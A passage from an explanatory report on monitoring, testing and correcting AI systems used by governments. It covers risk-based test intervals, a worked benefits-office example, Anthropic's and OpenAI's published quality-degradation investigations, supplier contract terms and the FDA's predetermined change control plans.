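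An agency's contracts can determine whether it is able to repeat its tests. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which Brookings had information. M-25-21 encourages agencies to consider contract terms on performance monitoring. However, GAO found that the policies of four agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security and VA, did not require them to collect lessons from their AI purchases. One office may therefore sign a contract without testing rights that another office already knows to request.

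### Choosing how often to test

With no agreed interval for repeating benchmarks, the Federation of American Scientists recommends basing it on risk. A simple model shows how. Let T be the time between tests in years, c the cost of one test, f the number of serious faults expected in a year, and h the harm a fault causes per year if nobody fixes it. A fault will go undetected for half an interval on average, so

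yearly cost = c ÷ T + f × h × T ÷ 2

The first term falls as tests become rarer, and the second rises. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (f × h))

Suppose a benchmark run costs the benefits office £1,000 in staff time, and the office expects two faults a year. Each fault adds 200 wrong drafts a month, or 2,400 a year, at an average cost of £50, so h is £120,000 a year. The best interval between runs is then T = √(2,000 ÷ 240,000) ≈ 0.091 years, or about 33 days, which supports monthly testing. If each fault did a hundredth of the harm, the best interval would be about 11 months.

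The formula assumes that the next test always catches the fault, but a small sample often misses it. It also requires an estimate of the harm from a wrongful refusal or a misidentified target, and people will disagree about that. Because the formula takes a square root, errors in this estimate have less effect on the interval. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the best interval is half the calculated one. Under this model, using a single interval for every government system would mean testing some too often and others too rarely.

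### Published results from GOV.UK Chat

In January 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service published findings from an early pilot of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using pages from the government's website. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. But the answers were not accurate enough for an official website, and a few contained invented information. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

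The accuracy checks therefore gave the team a reason to delay a launch that user ratings alone could have supported. That November, the government announced a further trial for up to 15,000 business users. By then the team had added guardrails, checks meant to stop the chatbot from answering unsuitable questions, such as requests for a political opinion.

Guardrails can prevent some bad answers, but they do not make the remaining answers more accurate. The public would learn more from published scores for both versions on the same questions, along with the number of questions the chatbot declined, than from an inventory entry that lists monitoring as in place.

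### Whether monitoring duties slow useful adoption

Agencies have limited staff, and experts who monitor a system have less time to build or improve one. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an Agriculture Department IT official described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" because of cuts. Delaying the adoption of an AI system also harms people if the alternative is a long queue. A claimant who waits three months for a correct decision may lose a home, just as one who is wrongly refused may.

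Monitoring can take up a much larger share of the time saved in a small deployment than in a large one. Suppose the benefits system saves caseworkers ten minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month, or about 1,670 hours. Checking 200 of those claims at half an hour each takes 100 hours, or 6% of the time saved. An office with only 200 claims a month would save about 33 hours, so checking every claim would take three times as long as the system saved. The objection is much stronger for small deployments, which may need to pool their results or check fewer cases over a longer period.

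Sample checks also take far less staff time than having a person review every output. An agency that can no longer review every output can still run the 100-hour sample check, and it needs the check more because nobody else will catch the errors. Sample checks alone would not satisfy M-25-21, which also requires suitable human oversight for high-impact uses.

The growth in federal AI is only limited evidence about whether the duties slow adoption. Reported uses rose by 69% in a year, even though agencies had been under similar rules since March 2024. But clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the rise, and many agencies had not documented the required practices, so the growth does not show how much full compliance would slow adoption. Brookings attributes slow adoption mainly to a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low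 public trust. Monitoring competes for the same staff, but it may also increase public trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues that risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress do a great deal to build trust in government AI.

VA's experience gives the objection some support. When the inspectors reviewed the scribe, which had the safeguards, it was still a pilot, while chat tools without them were already available to staff throughout the department. Other things could explain the difference, such as the need to connect a scribe to appointments and medical records. But even if the safeguards did delay the scribe, clinicians did not avoid its risks by waiting, because many could produce similar notes with a chat tool that nobody was monitoring. Applying the duties to the scribe but not to its substitute may have slowed the better-controlled option.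 VA must now also design safeguards for writing notes with chat tools, a practice that has already spread.

Weak coordination also seems to have caused some delay in the Department of Defense. Officials from four components told GAO that, during the council's long break, they had faced problems that collaboration could have helped solve. Air Force officials, for example, had difficulty learning about other components' practices while setting up their own oversight. Shared tests and advice might have saved them work.

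Agencies can request waivers when the duties would block critical work, but FedScoop found very few. The Department of Energy had one in use, for the independent review of a document search tool, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have found compliance manageable, but they also had easier ways to avoid the duties. A waiver requires a report to OMB, a published justification and a new certification every year, whereas Customs and Border Protection downgraded its traveller identity tool without publishing a reason. If OMB required the same evidence for a downgrade or a return to pilot status as for a waiver, it could learn which duties agencies find too burdensome and change them.

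## From a warning to a correction

US federal agencies must discontinue a high-impact AI use that breaks the rules, but most faults in live use need a milder response. After a warning, someone has to confirm the problem, judge how serious it is, find the cause and choose a response. They then have to test the correction and repair the decisions that already went wrong. At the invented benefits office, the warning is the fall in accuracy on self-employed claims after the allowance rules changed in April.

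### Confirming the problem and judging its severity

The office checks 80 self-employed claims a month and investigates if accuracy falls below 80%, 5 points under the 85% baseline. A system that is still 85% accurate will fall below that line by chance in about one month in twelve. A system with a fault that cuts its accuracy to 75% will fall below it in about four months in five. If such a fault is present in one month in ten, over 100 months the office will get about eight real warnings and eight false ones.

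If half the warnings turn out to be false, staff may stop taking them seriously, a problem called *alarm fatigue*. The remedy is to check a second sample of fresh claims, since the first may have looked bad only by chance. If the office checks 160 fresh claims and applies the same 80% line, it will dismiss nearly all the false warnings and confirm about nine in ten of the real ones.

Whether the office can wait for that second sample depends on the harm. The April fault adds 200 wrong drafts a month. At the rates in the earlier example, attentive caseworkers would issue 40 of them as decisions, and rushed caseworkers would issue 160. If many of these are refusals, the office should stop using the system for self-employed claims before confirming the fault. The office can wait if the fault only makes letters clumsy.

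### Tracing the cause

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats a system's behaviour as the joint result of its code, its data, the definitions that transform the data, the model, the prompt and the environment. A team can reproduce last month's behaviour only if it recorded all six. It can then restore them one at a time and see which one removes the errors. Even if all six stay the same, behaviour can become unacceptable when the rules change or people use the system differently, so the office must consider those changes too.

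| Suspected cause | What the office compares | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Original documents and the text the system received | The text is wrong or incomplete |
| Rules | Wrong drafts, sorted by the rule each one turns on | Errors cluster on one rule |
| Model version | Old and current versions on the same claims | The old version does better |
| Prompt or guidance | Old and current text with the same model | The old text gives better drafts |
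| Infrastructure | The same claims sent through different servers or at different times | Accuracy depends on the route or the time |
| Use | Decisions by different teams that receive similar drafts | Only some teams issue more wrong decisions |

Restoring one item at a time can miss a fault that arises only when changes combine, such as two prompt edits that are each harmless alone. The timing of a change can also mislead, because several things may have changed in the week before a warning.

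### Choosing a response

The office can continue, restrict the system, revert to an earlier version, retrain it or stop using it. If the system saves ten minutes a claim, sending the 1,000 self-employed claims straight to staff would take about 167 extra hours a month and remove all 200 extra wrong drafts. Stopping the system would take 1,670 extra hours and remove no more of these errors. Reverting is quick and works well when an update caused the fault, but here the earlier version would apply the same outdated rule. Alenezi recommends preparing a fallback in advance, such as a set of simple rules or a simpler model.

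An office that waits for a bad result before discussing what to do will be tempted to explain the result away. It can instead tie each threshold to an action and to a person:

| Finding on self-employed claims | Action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% right in the monthly sample | Continue | Nobody needs to |
| Under 80% in the monthly sample | Check 160 fresh claims within two weeks | Quality lead |
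| Under 80% in the fresh sample too | Send these claims straight to staff and trace the cause | Quality lead |
| Under 70%, or a sharp rise in wrongful refusals | Send these claims to staff the same day, then check fresh ones | Any duty manager |
| A confirmed fault that nobody can tie to one type of claim | Stop drafting for all claims | Head of the office |

The last column is there to ensure that every warning has an owner. The question at NIST's workshops about who can act on a finding reflects the same concern. The quality lead should be able to act without permission from a manager whose targets depend on the time the system saves.

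### Retraining on decisions the system has influenced

Retraining needs examples with correct answers, and the easiest to get are the office's own past decisions. But caseworkers made those decisions after seeing the system's drafts. The April fault affects 200 claims each month. Rushed staff correct 40 of the drafts and issue the other 160, so four out of five examples from these claims follow the old rule. A model that learns the most common answer will keep applying that rule, staff will keep missing most of the errors, and most of the next round of examples will follow the old rule too.

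The retrained version would appear 80% accurate on these claims when measured against the issued decisions, but it would be wrong on every one. With attentive staff, 160 of the 200 examples would follow the new rule, and retraining would probably work. Retraining on issued decisions therefore helps only where staff already catch most of the errors. An office that rents a language model and never retrains it has the same problem if it adds past decisions to the prompt or to the documents the system searches.

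The office can avoid this by training only on claims that caseworkers decided without seeing a draft, so it needs to record whether they saw one for each decision. Restricting the system helps because, while self-employed claims go straight to staff, the office gains 1,000 decisions a month made without a draft.

### Testing the correction and repairing past decisions

The office needs a pass mark for testing its updated guidance on the benchmark and in shadow mode. Alenezi calls a release test statistically sound if the chance of accepting an unacceptable system stays below a chosen limit. Suppose the office sets that limit at 5% for a system that is only 80% accurate on self-employed claims. With 200 claims, it must require at least 170 correct answers. A system whose true accuracy is back at 85% would pass that test only about half the time. With about 370 claims, it would pass about 80%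 of the time under the same limit.

Correcting the system does not fix wrong decisions that have already been issued. If the fault lasted ten weeks, it affected the drafts for about 2,300 self-employed claims and, with attentive staff, led to about 90 wrong decisions. If 10% of those claimants appeal, the office will hear from nine. Rereading all 2,300 files would take 1,150 hours. A faster way is to run the corrected system on the old files and have caseworkers read those where its draft differs from the issued decision. If the corrected system is 85% accurate, caseworkers would read about 410 files in about 205 hours and find about 77 of the 90 wrong decisions. They could find more by also reading every file that mentions the allowance.

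Finally, the office adds some of these claims to both the open and the locked half of its benchmark.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The AI company Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of one such sequence. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 start going to servers set up for much longer inputs |
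| 25–26 August | Software updates introduce two more faults |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests across servers makes the misrouting worse, and complaints spike |
| 31 August | Misrouting peaks at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the change that was corrupting some outputs |
| 4 September | It fixes the routing and reverses the third faulty change for the model Haiku 3.5 |
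| 12 September | It reverses that change for Opus 3 and announces that it has found the root causes |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud, but not yet all of Amazon's |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its account |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. The average understated how badly some users were affected. Once the wrong kind of server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too, so some people got repeated bad replies. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

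The causes were hard to separate because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. One fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A repair exposed another. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next *token* (a word or part of a word) and added a workaround. In August 2025 it fixed what it took to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and the shortcut now sometimes gave completely wrong results. This fault came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on.

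Anthropic reversed the faulty changes where it could and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had failed to reproduce the fault there. Customers had less information to help them repair past work. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice that gave exact start and end times for a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1. A customer could list everything the model had written in that period, but only some requests had gone wrong, and Anthropic's later account didn't describe a way to identify them.

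### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these measures missed the problems users were reporting. The models often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to the servers.

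At first, only a very large benchmark would have been likely to detect the misrouting. Suppose a model normally passes 90% of tasks and misrouting ruins every answer it affects. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the pass rate would fall to 89.3%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for checked cases, a benchmark would need about 11,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, about 35 tasks would have been enough. The real damage to each answer was milder, so more tasks would be needed in both cases. The tasks would also have to go through the same servers as customers' requests, because a test on separate, correctly configured servers would miss the misrouting no matter how many tasks it had.

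In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, committed to running evaluations continuously on its live systems, and added a pre-release test for unexpected characters. It also planned tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy.

### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool, Codex, the following month. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how complaints grew after a new model launched in September, although OpenAI's own use and main product figures showed no problem. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 software switches that could make one user's version differ from another's. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware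 that had handled it. A dedicated team then spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

The team found no single large fault. Older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Codex summarises long conversations to save space, and accuracy fell with each summary. A software fault that made answers switch language mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also ruled out several possible causes, including two months of prompt changes and two stray line breaks in each request. OpenAI then made the team permanent.

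Anthropic had to investigate again in spring 2026, as it reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All three causes were attempts to improve something else:

| Change to Claude Code | Purpose | Effect on quality | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model lost track of its reasons | 26 March to 10 April |
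| A prompt instruction to keep replies short | Less wordy output | One evaluation fell by 3% | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic had promised better evaluations seven months earlier, but at first neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The prompt instruction had passed weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations during the investigation revealed the drop. The reasoning change was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic had seen slightly lower intelligence in its tests and judged the loss worthwhile.

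The 2025 changes may still have helped with the faults they targeted. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers running its models had not caused the decline, and all three causes were in the products built around the models. Any faults that the new evaluations caught before release would never appear in a public account. But users again noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it, and according to Fortune (2026), several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt, having more staff use the public version, and releasing risky changes gradually.

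### What a deployer needs from its supplier

In these cases the developer controlled the software, but its customers held much of the evidence. LeadDev reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files from Claude Code and concluded that the tool had begun editing code before reading enough of it. A benefits office would also hold the evidence of errors, but could not see which server or software version produced a draft. Rao and colleagues found poor sharing of information about data and model components as well as incidents.

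A contract can require some of that information. The office could ask for these terms:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes to prompts, default settings and serving software, as well as models | The 2025 faults at Anthropic came with no new model version |
| Access to the old configuration for a fixed period | The office can compare the two, and revert |
| A reference number for every request | The developer can trace a wrong draft, as OpenAI learned to do |
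| Start and end times for each fault, with a list of affected requests | The office knows which decisions to reopen |
| The right to keep logs and use them for testing | The office can show that quality has fallen |
| A named contact and a deadline for replies | A warning reaches somebody who can act on it |

Public notices may be too vague to replace these terms. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), its first notice about a problem with GPT-6.1 Sol on 27 October 2026, named three affected interfaces but did not specify whether answers were wrong, slow or missing. Customers also want to hear about smaller changes. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked Anthropic to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed". But notice alone is a weak safeguard. Anthropic announced the reduced reasoning inside Claude Code and showed people how to change it, but most kept the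 new default.

A small office may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, though a government could negotiate them once for all its agencies. Even without them, the office needs nobody's permission to restrict its own use of the system.

### Corrections approved in advance

Regulation can slow a correction if every change to an approved product needs a new review. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes together with the device itself, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer describe the specific changes it plans, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation should cover how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain the model. Once the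 FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps this approach.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the targets set for the original, for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out in people without it. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

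*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such plans, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have risen since, because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. But most of the AI devices on the market are older than the final guidance. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the total authorised by mid-2025 at more than 1,247. The count of 28 does not show how many manufacturers have used their plans, or whether patients benefited.

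The benefits office could borrow the idea by having its managers approve in advance any update to the guidance documents that follows a change in the law, provided that the system then passes the benchmark and the 370-claim test. A new model would still need a full review. Such a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so it would have worked much better for the April rule change than for a fault like Anthropic's, where engineers first had to find out what was broken.
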